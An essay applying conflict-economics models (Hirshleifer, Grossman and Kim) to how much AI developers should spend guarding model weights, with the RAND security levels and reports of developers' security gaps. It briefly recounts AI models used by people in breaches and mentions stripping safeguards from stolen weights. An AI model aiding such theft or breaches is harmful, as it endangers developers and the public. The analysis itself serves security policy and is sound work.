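# How much to spend on guarding AI model weights: economic models of predation and fortification

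## Model weights, their would-be thieves and the cost of guarding them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training. A large model has many billions of them, and together they hold all of its abilities, from writing software to finding flaws in other people's software. Developers store the weights in files, which are worth stealing because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Guarding the files takes money and staff and slows other work, so each developer has to decide how much protection is worthwhile, and governments have to decide whether that is enough for everyone else. Economists have studied a general version of this problem since the 1980s. In their models, one party produces things, another may try to take them, and any resources either side uses for guarding or attacking are no longer available for production.

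### What a thief would get

Developers spend billions of dollars making their models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), a Hebrew-language news report. A thief pays only for the break-in and the chips to run the stolen model. Unlike the victim of an ordinary theft, the developer still has its own copy afterwards, which changes the economics a good deal.

A stolen copy also lacks some of the developer's protections. A customer of ChatGPT or Claude sends requests to computers that the developer controls, where the developer can screen them, log them and close the account. Someone with stolen weights, as ynet noted, could run the model with no oversight from the company. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about that report on the security blog ai.rud.is, two models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have identical weights, so a thief who took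 the weights of one, Fable 5, would also have the other, Mythos 5. Fable 5 went on general release with extra classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 stayed on invitation-only access because Anthropic's tests had found a large increase in its ability to attack computer systems.

Unauthorised access to a model is bad too, but a developer can end it by cancelling the key, which doesn't work once someone has a copy of the weights. In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, ai.rud.is reported, and the contractors never reached the weights.

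For most purposes, buying access to a model is still easier than stealing its weights. Another route is distillation, which means training one's own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic expects theft to become comparatively more attractive when developers check their customers more strictly or make outputs harder to distil, because these measures make unrestricted use harder to get by other means. This is an argument from incentives, and the size of the effect is unknown.

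### Five levels of security

The usual scale for measuring protection has five security levels. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute with long ties to national security work. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a developer at that level can probably keep out.

| Level | Strongest attacker a developer can probably stop | Rough size of the attacker's effort |
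| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of the leading cyber-capable states | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

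The attacker's budget rises a millionfold between SL1 and SL5. This figure understates the gap, because a state agency already owns tools and infrastructure it can use in an operation. The scale covers physical as well as digital attacks, so a developer with excellent network security but a poorly guarded server room would still score badly.

RAND sorted attackers largely by headcount and money, but AI may be making these a poorer guide to what an attacker can do. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals has collapsed. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) recounts how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic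 model. Breaking into a company is only a first step towards stealing its weights, so the episode is limited evidence about weight theft.

States can use the same tools. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* story that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies' networks, including sensitive ones that the CIA and FBI use. The hackers apparently used Artex, an AI-powered tool that can automate attacks on many organisations. If the suspicion is right, the kind of attacker that AI developers worry about most has already breached some government networks, although no developer has publicly confirmed losing a leading model's weights to a state.

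### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were rated at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied the security of both companies, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters said it could not independently verify the story.

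Anthropic disputes how the story characterised the assessments, saying that RAND carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precision of the rating, since an outsider can miss a control that works well and can just as easily credit one that staff routinely bypass. It is a much weaker objection to the main finding, because Anthropic has published nearly the same finding about itself.

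Anthropic's own standard for protecting its stronger models has a confusingly similar name, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), but belongs to a separate scale. In its February 2026 risk report, the company described ASL-3 as a high degree of protection against most attackers. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can build new attacks out of "zero-days", flaws that a software maker does not yet know about. It also excluded insiders who are sophisticated or have standing access to systems that process the weights. The company wrote that defending against state attackers and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved."

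In the August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days were still out of scope. According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, can meet the standard of defending against them. Faisal reported that the company also said it was investing heavily to do so. The exception for insiders may explain the "just below" in the leaked rating. RAND's SL3 attackers include insiders as well as crime syndicates, so a programme that leaves out sophisticated insiders would plausibly fall a little short of that level.

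Both risk reports list the same ten controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive parts of the network. Anthropic describes its weights as multi-terabyte files. Sending two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second and more than eighteen days at a hundredth of that speed, so a low enough limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. Another control requires a second employee to approve any request for access to the weights. Employees' devices run only software that the company has approved in advance, and privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The public version of the August report withholds caveats on six of the ten controls, so an outside reader cannot tell how well they work.

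These measures also get in the way of honest employees. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that, for Rosen, better protection would involve, among other things, isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what staff can see, which could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on security. Judging whether she is right requires some account of how much they should spend.

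### From guns to walls

Much of economics assumes that people own what they make. Jack Hirshleifer dropped that assumption in a series of papers, among them *The Paradox of Power* (1991). Two rivals each divide their resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, and each side's share depends on its relative fighting effort. In the simplest version, the share equals that side's fighting effort divided by the total for both sides.

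Suppose each side has 100 units of resources, and each unit not spent on guns makes one unit of goods. With no guns and an even split, each side gets 100 units of goods. If the first side puts 30 units into guns and the second puts in 10, total goods fall to 70 + 90 = 160. The first side takes three quarters of them, or 120, and the second is left with 40. The first side has gained 20 units by arming, but the two together have lost 40. Conflict economics starts from this loss, which occurs even without any fighting.

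Stergios Skaperdas, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992), studied a similar trade-off and showed that the two sides need not fight. If guns barely change the odds of winning, both may do better by putting everything into production, even when they meet only once and have no court to appeal to.

In Hirshleifer's and Skaperdas's models, a gun both protects the owner's share and takes from the rival's. That suits two armies but not AI developers, since requiring a second signature on access requests can't help a developer steal another's model. Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995) separates offensive weapons, which can only take property, from fortifications, which can only protect it. In their model, property also has an owner before any conflict begins, whereas Hirshleifer's rivals fight over a common pot.

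The link between the two kinds of spending is a *contest function*, a formula that turns what each side spends into a result:

p = 1 / (1 + θg/h)

Here g is what the attacker spends on attacking and h is what the defender spends on guarding. The effectiveness of attack, θ (theta), is the number of units of guarding needed to offset one unit of attack. The result, p, is security, which Grossman and Kim define as the share of the property that the owner keeps. Partial theft hardly applies to weights, so the natural adaptation is to read p as the chance that nobody steals them.

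Suppose the attacker spends 10, the defender spends 20, and θ is 2. Then θg/h = 2 × 10/20 = 1, and p = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The defender has spent twice as much as the attacker but has only even odds, because it takes two units of guarding to offset each unit of attack. If θ were 1, the same spending would give p = 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3.

Each extra unit of guarding raises p by less than the one before. With θ at 2 and the attacker spending 10, raising h from 20 to 40 lifts p from 50% to 67%. Raising h to 80 lifts p only to 80%, and reaching 90% takes an h of 180. In this formula, p reaches 100% only if the attacker chooses to spend nothing (g = 0), in which case any positive amount of guarding is enough.

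The formula is convenient but fairly rough. Only the ratio of g to h counts, so a defender who spends $20 against an attacker's $10 is exactly as safe as one who spends $20 million against $10 million. It also treats guarding as a single quantity that a developer can increase smoothly. Real defences have weak points, and a large budget for network security does little to stop a bribed engineer. Adjusting θ can account for some of this, but makes θ very hard to estimate.

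The attacker's and the defender's spending depend on each other, so the solution to these models is an *equilibrium*. This is a pair of choices, not necessarily good for anyone, where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

It also matters who decides first. Take an invented case in which the developer can guard weakly, at no cost, or strongly, at a cost of 10. An attack costs the thief 5. Against weak guarding it always succeeds, and against strong guarding it succeeds one time in ten. A successful theft brings the thief 20 and costs the developer 40. The average results are:

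| | Thief attacks | Thief stays away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak guarding | Developer −40, thief +15 | Developer 0, thief 0 |
| Strong guarding | Developer −14, thief −3 | Developer −10, thief 0 |

If both sides decide at once, without knowing the other's choice, no cell of the table is an equilibrium. A developer who expects no attack would rather save the 10, but a thief who expects weak guarding would rather attack, which makes strong guarding the better choice for the developer. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with the developer guarding strongly five times in six and the thief attacking a little over a quarter of the time. The developer loses about 11.1 on average, and the chance of a successful theft is about 7%.

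Now suppose the developer moves first, committing to strong guarding that the thief sees before deciding whether to attack. The thief would lose 3 on average by attacking, so it stays away. The developer loses 10 instead of 11.1, and the weights are safe. This works only if the thief can see the guarding and believes it will stay in place, which is easier to arrange with a stone wall than with a rule about who may approve a file transfer.

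## The "swords or plowshares" model worked through

In the invented case above, the developer could choose only between weak and strong guarding. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, let the owner choose any amount, so their model gives the amount it should spend. The owner first sets its guarding, h, and cannot change it later. The attacker sees h and then sets its attack spending, g.

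The full model has two parties who each own property and can attack the other. Each unit of resources a party uses for guarding or attacking reduces its production by one unit. Because this rate is constant, a party's own defenses don't affect whether attacking the other is worthwhile, provided it has resources to spare. Solving for one owner and one attacker therefore solves the whole model.

The property is worth n to its owner. Fighting may destroy some of what the attacker seizes. If it ruins 20%, the attacker gets the other 80%, and a, the thief's gain, is 0.8. The owner loses everything the attacker seizes, an assumption that has to change for property a thief only copies.

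### When an attack pays

The attacker's profit is

a(1 − p)n − g

where p, the share the owner keeps, is 1/(1 + θg/h) as before. Suppose that n is 100, a is 0.8 and θ is 0.5. The first small amount of attack spending brings in θan/h for each unit spent. Against guarding of 20, that is 0.5 × 0.8 × 100/20 = 2, so attacking pays. Against guarding of 50 it is only 0.8, and the attacker would lose money. Later units always bring in less than earlier ones, so if the first doesn't pay, none of them do. The attacker therefore stays home once

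h ≥ θan

which is 40 in this example. This is full deterrence, or what Grossman and Kim call a "nonaggressive equilibrium". Guarding of 40 would not stop a determined attacker who didn't care about the cost. It only makes the attack a bad investment.

If the owner spends less than that, the attacker keeps adding to g until the last unit brings back exactly one unit:

g = (√(θanh) − h)/θ

If the owner spends 10 on guarding, the attacker spends g = (√400 − 10)/0.5 = 20 on the attack. The owner keeps 1/(1 + 0.5 × 20/10) = 1/2 of its property. The attacker seizes the other 50 units, but the fighting destroys 10 of them. Subtracting the 20 spent on the attack from the remaining 40 leaves the attacker a profit of 20.

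### How much the owner spends

An owner who can predict this reply can work out what each level of guarding will achieve. Putting the attacker's g into the formula for p gives

p = √(h/θan)

Security, the share of property an owner keeps, equals the square root of the owner's spending divided by the deterrent amount. An owner who spends a quarter of the deterrent amount keeps half of its property, as in the example just given (10 out of 40). To keep 90%, it must spend 81% of the deterrent amount.

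The owner maximises pn − h, which is what it has left after paying for guarding. If the attacker is stronger (θ = 1) and fighting destroys nothing (a = 1), deterrence now costs 100 for property worth 100.

| Owner spends on guarding | Attacker spends | Owner keeps | Left for the owner after guarding | Attacker's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
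| 64 | 16 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The best amount of guarding is 25. Increasing it to 64 would save another 30 units of property but cost another 39. The owner therefore knowingly accepts losing half of what it has, which is called tolerated predation.

Attack spending in the table rises and then falls as protection increases. Barely protected property takes little effort to seize, and heavily protected property isn't worth much effort, so the attacker spends the most at levels in between. An owner who improves very weak defences should therefore expect the attacker to spend more at first, even though the improvement is worth making.

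Whether the owner goes all the way to deterrence depends on what the last bit of guarding is worth. Just short of deterrence, one more unit of guarding saves 1/(2θa) units of property. When θa is 0.2, that is 2.5 units, so the owner may as well finish the job. When θa is 1, it is only half a unit, and the owner should have stopped earlier. The dividing line is where the last unit saves exactly one, at θa = 1/2. The solution has two branches:

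if θa ≤ 1/2, then h = θan and p = 1

if θa > 1/2, then h = n/(4θa) and p = 1/(2θa)

| θa | Spent on guarding, as a share of n | Share the owner keeps | Left after guarding, as a share of n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

Spending on guarding rises with the effectiveness of attack, θa, and then falls. Up to θa = 0.5, the owner buys complete safety, which costs more as the attacker gets stronger. Beyond that point, complete safety costs more than it is worth. A stronger attacker also cancels out more of each unit of guarding, so the owner buys less. The owner may give up on deterrence while it can still afford it. At θa = 0.75, deterrence would cost 75 units out of 100 and leave the owner with 25. If the owner spends about 33 instead, it has about 67 left before the attack and about 33 after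 it.

The owner never spends more than half of what the property is worth, but its budget alone is a poor guide to how safe the property is. An owner who spends 20% of n may be facing θa = 0.2 and losing nothing, or θa = 1.25 and losing 60%. Anne Neuberger may well be right that AI companies spend too little on security for the risks they describe, but in this model a self-interested owner would also choose a small budget against an attacker it had no hope of deterring.

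### How realistic are the two outcomes?

Full deterrence is close to most people's everyday experience. Grossman observes in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* (2001) that most belongings and national borders go unchallenged most of the time. He considers other explanations for this. Attacking might have a large fixed cost, laws and customs might partly protect property, or people who deal with each other repeatedly might learn to leave each other's property alone. He thinks these can account for some cases, but that property is often safe without them. Deterrence requires only that the owner guards first, that the owner can't reverse the guarding, and that θ is small enough. The owner must move first because some attack always takes place when both sides move at once. Deterrence would also explain why nearly everyone protects their property and few people become burglars.

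Tolerated predation has an odd result when attack is very effective. If θ is 2 and fighting destroys nothing, an owner with 100 units of property ends up with 12.5 and the attacker gains 56.25. The owner would do better to hand over the property and then attack to get it back. Grossman's 2001 paper, in which both sides move at once, keeps θ below 1 to rule this out. The 1995 model has the same limit when a = 1, since the owner and the attacker each end up with 25 at θ = 1.

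That restriction seems sensible for farmland or jewellery, which two neighbours could in principle swap. But a developer can't trade places with a foreign intelligence service, so a high θ isn't absurd for model weights.

### Why the share doesn't depend on the value

The value n appears in the formula for h but not in the one for p. Suppose θ and a are both 1. An owner with property worth $1 billion spends $250 million on guarding it, the attacker spends $250 million, and the owner keeps half. If the property is worth $10 billion, each side spends $2.5 billion and the owner still keeps half. Both sides increase their spending in proportion to the property's value, so p stays the same.

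*領有権をめぐる紛争と生産性格差* (Azuma 2012), a Japanese working paper from Doshisha University on territorial disputes, derives the same result for land. When disputed territory becomes more valuable, the two countries fight harder over it, but the border ends up in the same place.

The guarding needed is no longer proportional to the property's value if a fixed amount is added on either side. Grossman shows that a fixed cost of attacking can make property safe with no guarding, provided the cost is large compared with the property's value. Help from laws or customs works in a similar way. Suppose that θa is 0.2 and that such help is worth 20 units of guarding. Property worth 100 then needs no guarding by its owner, since deterrence takes exactly 20 units. Property worth 1,000 needs 200 units, so its owner has to supply the other 180. Break-ins at AI companies surely have some fixed costs, such as learning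 how the target's systems work, so a more valuable model is probably harder to keep safe than the formula implies.

### The same model in other notation

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, credit Grossman and Kim with a contest function that looks different. With one unit of spending counting as one unit of force, it is

p = φh/(φh + (1 − φ)g)

where φ (phi) is the owner's chance of winning when both sides spend the same. Dividing the top and bottom by φh turns it back into the formula used here, with θ = (1 − φ)/φ. If equal spending gives the owner a two-thirds chance, φ is 2/3 and θ is 1/2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the defender typically has the advantage, though not always, which would put θ below 1 in most cases. They also treat p as a probability of winning, so there is a precedent for reading it as a chance when the property is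 a set of weights.

Azuma's paper contains the whole model in a more general form. He writes the destroyed share as β, so a is 1 − β, and considers only cases where both sides have resources left for production. He notes that Grossman and Kim gave both sides the same technology, whereas he lets the sides differ in how well they produce, attack and defend. When the sides are equally productive and each unit of resources makes one unit of goods, his equations reduce to the two branches above.

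When the owner and the attacker are not equally productive, θ has to be multiplied by the owner's productivity divided by the attacker's. Suppose θa is 0.4. With equal productivity, the owner deters the attacker by putting 40 of its 100 units of resources into guarding. Now suppose the owner makes two units of goods from each unit of resources and the attacker makes one. Deterrence still takes 40 units of resources, but these could have produced 80 units of goods. The adjusted θa is 0.8, so the owner tolerates some predation. It puts about 16 units of resources into guarding, which could have produced about 31 units of goods, and keeps 62.5% of its property.

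So an owner with very productive uses for its resources will guard less, and an attacker with good alternatives is easier to deter. An AI developer whose best engineers could be working on the next model is one such owner. Azuma, who is concerned with countries, suggests that a country whose productivity growth slows sharply may pursue territorial claims more eagerly, because it gains less from using the same resources at home.

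### More security can leave everyone worse off

Grossman and Kim describe the relation between welfare and security as "complex", and a worked example shows why. Two identical parties each have 100 units of property at stake, and a = 1, so fighting destroys nothing. Each party takes from the other exactly as much as it loses, so only their spending on guarding and attack makes them poorer.

| θ | Share each owner keeps | Spent on guarding | Spent on attack | Total spent per party |
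| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 100% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5 | 18.75 | 31.25 |

The parties are equally well off at θ = 0.5, where property is perfectly safe, and at θ = 1, where it is only half safe. They are better off at θ = 2 than at θ = 0.5, even though each keeps only a quarter of its own property. Perfect safety at θ = 0.5 uses up half of what it protects. An owner still has good reason to choose this protection, because the owner would bear the whole loss from a theft and someone else would get the gain.

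If θ stays at 1 but fighting ruins 80% of what an attacker seizes, so that a = 0.2, the attacker has so little to gain that 20 units of guarding are enough to deter it. Each party is then 30 units better off than when fighting ruins nothing. Azuma, citing Grossman and Kim, notes that when attacks are very destructive, deterrence is best for each country separately and for the two together.

Moderate destruction, however, leaves each party worse off than no destruction. If fighting ruins a quarter of what the attacker seizes, attacks still take place, and each party loses 58 units (33 to guarding, 17 to attack and 8 in ruined goods), compared with 50 when fighting ruins nothing.

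These results assume that conflict destroys the same share of the prize however much the parties spend. *The Costs of Conflict* criticises Grossman and Kim's paper and several later ones for this assumption, because it makes a fist fight as destructive as a battle with tanks. If heavier spending on attack destroyed more of the prize, large attacks would be less attractive than the formulas imply.

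Grossman and Kim (1996), in *Inequality, Predation and Welfare*, go further and describe a society in which tolerating predators is best for everyone, including the predators. Its privileged members are good at producing and its unprivileged members are not, but anyone can choose to live by taking from others. The privileged decide together how much every producer will spend on guarding. They can set spending high enough to make predation unattractive to everybody, or set it lower and accept that the unprivileged will live by predation.

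Their choice depends on how many people are unprivileged and how wide the gap is between them and the privileged. Deterring the unprivileged takes more guarding when they earn little from honest work, and it isn't worthwhile if there are few of them. The choice also depends on how much consumption is lost per unit of guarding effort, which the paper calls γ (gamma). When γθ is 0.5 and a privileged producer makes 50% more than an unprivileged one, deterrence is worthwhile only if at least a third of the population is unprivileged.

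Tolerating predation wastes whatever the predators could have produced, while deterring it takes time and effort from every producer. Grossman and Kim find that when a society's average skill is high enough, tolerating predation can waste less. The arrangement that gives everyone the most to consume is then an unequal one in which the unprivileged live by predation. Grossman and Kim add that destruction, which this model leaves out, would make such a result less likely. The result also applies to people who share an economy, and it counts the thieves' gains as much as the owners' losses. Few people who worry about stolen model weights would count them equally.

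### Predators who produce nothing

In the 1995 model, nobody stops producing altogether. Some real predators have, and Grossman and Kim (1996), in *Predation and production*, give the examples of professional thieves and of the Vikings and the Mongols at certain stages of their histories. They also quote Adam Smith's remark that a wealthy nation is the most likely to be attacked.

In this version, only one side is a potential predator, and it can produce, attack, or do some of each. The other side, the prey, divides its resources between production and fortifications. This is closer to the situation of an AI developer guarding its weights, since the developer isn't planning to raid the thief.

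The model's main prediction is that the predator's behaviour changes twice as attack becomes more effective relative to defence. At first it does not attack. Then it switches to full predation, putting all its resources into attack. When attack is more effective still, it goes back to producing and attacks with only part of its resources.

The last step is surprising, but a simplified example gives the same order. It uses the 1995 formulas instead of the 1996 paper's algebra, and adds a limit of 10 units on the attacker's spending. The prey has 100 units at stake, and fighting destroys none of them.

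| θ | Prey spends on guarding | Attacker spends, out of 10 | Share the prey keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 21.6 | 10 | 68% |
| 8 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 6% |

At θ = 0.2 the prey deters the attacker. At θ = 1 deterrence would take everything the prey has, so it guards moderately. The attacker would like to spend about 25 against that level of guarding but has only 10, so it spends all of it. At θ = 8 guarding is nearly useless, so the prey does very little of it. The attacker can take 94% of the property with a little over half its budget, and it puts the rest into production, where it is worth more.

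The prey also stops deterring at a lower θ when the attacker has a small budget. In this example it stops once θ passes about a third, rather than a half as it would against an attacker with ample resources. This is because a poor attacker can do only limited damage, but deterring it completely takes as much guarding as deterring a rich one. In *Predation and Accumulation*, Grossman and Kim (1995) study a version of the model that runs over generations and likewise find that owners tolerate a predator who is poor compared with them.

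### Testing the model in a laboratory

Carter and Anderton (2001), in *An experimental test of a predator–prey model of appropriation*, had people play the 1996 model. Participants alternated between defence and offence. The defence player first divided an endowment between production and guarding. The offence player saw that decision and then divided another endowment between production and predation. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, explain that each defence player met each offence player only once, in random order. If the same two people had kept meeting, they might have reached a truce for reasons outside the model.

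Carter and Anderton varied the effectiveness of offence to see whether predation would go from zero to full to partial. Over eight decision periods, play converged clearly and substantially on the predicted outcomes, mostly in the first several periods. In the working-paper version, *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (1997), Anderton and Carter concluded that standard game theory may be particularly well suited to studying conflict.

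This is good evidence that people can reach the predicted outcome when they see the other side's guarding, understand the payoffs and get several attempts. But the players needed some practice, which is a reason for caution. A developer deciding how to protect its best model has little experience of losing one and isn't told the payoffs.

Duffy and Kim's own experiment had three sessions, in each of which ten people played 30 rounds. In every round, each player chose to be a producer or a predator, and producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. The contest function had the same form, with θ set at 3.4, so offence was strong. In equilibrium, about 77% of the players should be predators, and the producers should spend about 77% of their time on defence.

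Group results were generally close to this, but producers often defended too little, which attracted too many predators. The problem eased over time but didn't disappear. In a few rounds of one session, every player chose predation, so nobody produced anything.

In three further sessions, an eleventh player, who earned the same as a producer, moved first and set one level of defence for all the producers. The others saw this level before choosing their roles. Defence could be set only in steps of ten percentage points, so the lowest level that made production the better choice was 80%. In the model, that level leaves each producer with nearly four times as much to consume as in the equilibrium without a first mover, because no predators remain. The groups almost fully reached this outcome, and did so much faster than the groups without a first mover had reached theirs. Some first movers set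 less defence, hoping that everyone would still produce, but had little success.

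## Changing the model for property that is copied, not taken

In Grossman and Kim's model, the owner loses whatever the attacker seizes. An owner whose information is copied still has it, and this difference has caused American courts some trouble. On his last day at Goldman Sachs, a programmer named Sergey Aleynikov copied more than 500,000 lines of source code, most of it the bank's own, to a server in Germany. As Field explains in *U.S. v. Aleynikov*, a federal appeals court threw out his conviction for transporting stolen goods, partly because he had not deprived Goldman of the use of its code. New York's highest court later considered the same act under a state law and held that someone can intend to appropriate source code without intending to deprive the owner of it, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2018).

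Goldman still had its trading system, but it stood to lose its advantage over anyone else who had the code. That loss need not have matched the gain to Aleynikov's new employer. The US trade secrets statute treats the two amounts separately, allowing a court to award the owner's actual loss plus any unjust enrichment not already counted in that loss.

### What a stolen copy is worth, and to whom

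The original model needs only one number, a, to relate the thief's gain to the owner's loss. When the thief takes a copy, the gain no longer determines the loss, so the model needs a separate number for each, and a third for the harm to everyone else.

The developer's loss, λ (lambda), is the share of the model's value n that the developer loses when the model is stolen. The developer can still sell access after a theft, so λ may be well below 1. *Keeping Secrets* (Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda, 2016) studies a related case, in which a secret loses value as more people hold it, and shows that the original holder can still do very well even when its protection looks weak. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft can imperil a developer's business. Nobody has measured λ for model weights, and there is little data to measure it from. The *International AI Safety Report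 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

The thief's gain is still a, but it is no longer related to destruction. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) takes the gain to be the training cost that the thief avoids. Better algorithms and cheaper chips were cutting that cost by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, weights that would save a thief 80 units today would save 20 in a year and 5 in two years. Running the model may also cost the thief more than the original training did. Ord was considering a future in which training stayed at about the scale of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Training has since grown well beyond that scale, but an individual model still gets cheaper to reproduce as it ages.

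Avoided training cost is a sensible measure of the gain only for a thief who could have trained the model. For a thief who lacks the chips or staff to do so at any price, the gain is whatever it can do with the model, and a could be above 1.

Society's loss, Λ (capital lambda), is the developer's own loss plus the harm to everyone else. A thief can strip out a model's safeguards and pass the model on, as *AI Security Priorities* points out, and countries can lose years of technological advantage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reputational, legal and commercial pressures push developers towards caution, but whoever ends up with the weights is free of those pressures. This harm doesn't depend on what the model earns, so Λ can also be above 1.

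Interpreting p as the chance of no theft assumes that theft is all-or-nothing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) likewise assumes that part of an AI model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. This seems reasonable, since an AI model normally needs all its layers to produce an answer.

### Inventors and pirates

Grossman's *Inventors and Pirates* (2000) had already extended the model from land and goods to ideas. In his model, everyone capable of creative work chooses to be either an inventor or a pirate, whichever pays better. Inventors divide their time between creating ideas and guarding them. Piracy includes any way of capturing the market value of someone else's ideas, even legal imitation.

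He defines guarding broadly, as any costly activity that makes ideas harder to pirate, such as locking the premises, encrypting files, filing patents and hiring lawyers. Choosing to work on a less valuable idea because it is harder to copy also counts. An AI developer does something similar if it runs its best model only in its most secure data centres and turns away customers it could have served elsewhere. That cost belongs in h, even though it would not appear in a security budget.

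The contest function has the same form as before:

p = 1 / (1 + θR/G)

R is the number of pirates per inventor, and G is the number of hours an inventor spends guarding for each hour spent creating. p is the share of an idea's saleable value that the inventor keeps, and θ depends on the law as well as technology. For example, music compression raised θ, and better encryption would lower it.

Each inventor takes the number of pirates as given and does best by setting G = √(θR). People switch between inventing and piracy until they would earn the same from either, which happens when G = θ. Both conditions hold only if R = G = θ. If θ = 2, there are two pirates for every inventor, and inventors spend two hours guarding for every hour creating and keep a third of what their ideas sell for.

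Piracy never disappears in this model. Even when θ is 0.1, one person in eleven is a pirate. In the 1995 model, an owner would have deterred such a weak attacker, because the owner's guarding determined whether the attacker came. Here, each inventor is one among many and can't affect how many people become pirates.

Grossman then supposes that a few people are geniuses, far better than the rest at having ideas but no better at pirating them. If geniuses are rare and talented enough, they all invent and everyone else pirates. Suppose there are two geniuses for every 25 ordinary people, each genius is a hundred times as talented, and θ is still 2. The table sets the average person's potential output at 100.

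| | Inventors' time spent guarding | Share inventors keep | Value created per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone equally talented | 67% | 33% | 11.1 |
| A few geniuses, guarding as they like | 83% | 17% | 14.8 |
| The same geniuses, guarding less | 67% | 7% | 29.6 |
| Enough guarding to end piracy | over 99% | 100% | 0.5 |

Geniuses make ideas less secure because they attract many pirates. But more gets created than if the same total talent were spread evenly, because less of that talent is wasted on piracy.

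Comparing the two middle rows shows that if the geniuses agreed to guard less, they would all still be inventors and would create twice as much. Each guards more than this because a sale that goes to a pirate is a loss to the inventor but not to society as a whole. Grossman concludes that intellectual property is probably too secure. He adds that a proper study of welfare would also count the cost of running the legal system and the benefit to consumers when piracy lowers prices, which would strengthen his conclusion.

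Applying that conclusion to model weights would be a mistake. Grossman assumes that an idea brings in the same total income however many pirates sell it, so the pirates gain exactly what the inventor loses. That might describe a rival company selling access to a stolen model. But a foreign intelligence agency that uses one to break into computer networks takes few sales from the developer and does harm that his model leaves out. His pirates are also people who could have been inventors, and their gains count toward social welfare. If they were outsiders whose gains didn't count, or if they used the ideas to hurt people, the case for guarding less would weaken or reverse. The owner and society can still want different amounts of guarding, but for weights the owner will probably want less than society does.

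### The adapted model

What follows is an adaptation of the 1995 model to weights, not something that Grossman and Kim published. It keeps their thief and changes the owner. The developer chooses h to maximise

n − λ(1 − p)n − h

which is the value of the model, minus the average loss from theft, minus the cost of guarding. The thief's profit is still a(1 − p)n − g. It therefore responds to guarding exactly as before, and security is still p = √(h/θan) until guarding reaches the deterrent amount, θan.

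One more unit of guarding now saves the developer λn/(2√(θanh)). The saving shrinks as h grows, and the developer stops when it falls to one unit. Just short of full deterrence it is λ/(2θa). If that is still one or more, the developer goes all the way. The solution again has two branches:

if θa ≤ λ/2, then h = θan and p = 1

if θa > λ/2, then h = λ²n/(4θa) and p = λ/(2θa)

With λ at 1, these are the original formulas. The developer never spends more than half of what a theft would cost it.

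Suppose the model is worth 100, a theft would cost its developer 20 (λ = 0.2), and θa is 0.5. The developer spends 0.04 × 100/(4 × 0.5) = 2 on guarding, or 2% of the model's value, and has only a 20% chance of keeping the weights from a thief. The average loss from theft is 16, so theft and guarding together cost it 18, while full deterrence would cost 50. On these numbers, it makes financial sense for the developer to accept an 80% chance of theft.

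Replacing λ with Λ gives the level of spending that would be best for society. Λ counts the harm to everyone except the thief, whose gains are deliberately excluded. If Λ is 1, a theft does harm worth 100, five times the developer's own loss. Society would then pay the full 50 for deterrence, because the alternative is to spend 2 and lose 80 on average. 0.5 is the highest θa at which society would pay the full cost of deterrence.

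The next table keeps λ at 0.2 and Λ at 1 and varies the effectiveness of attack.

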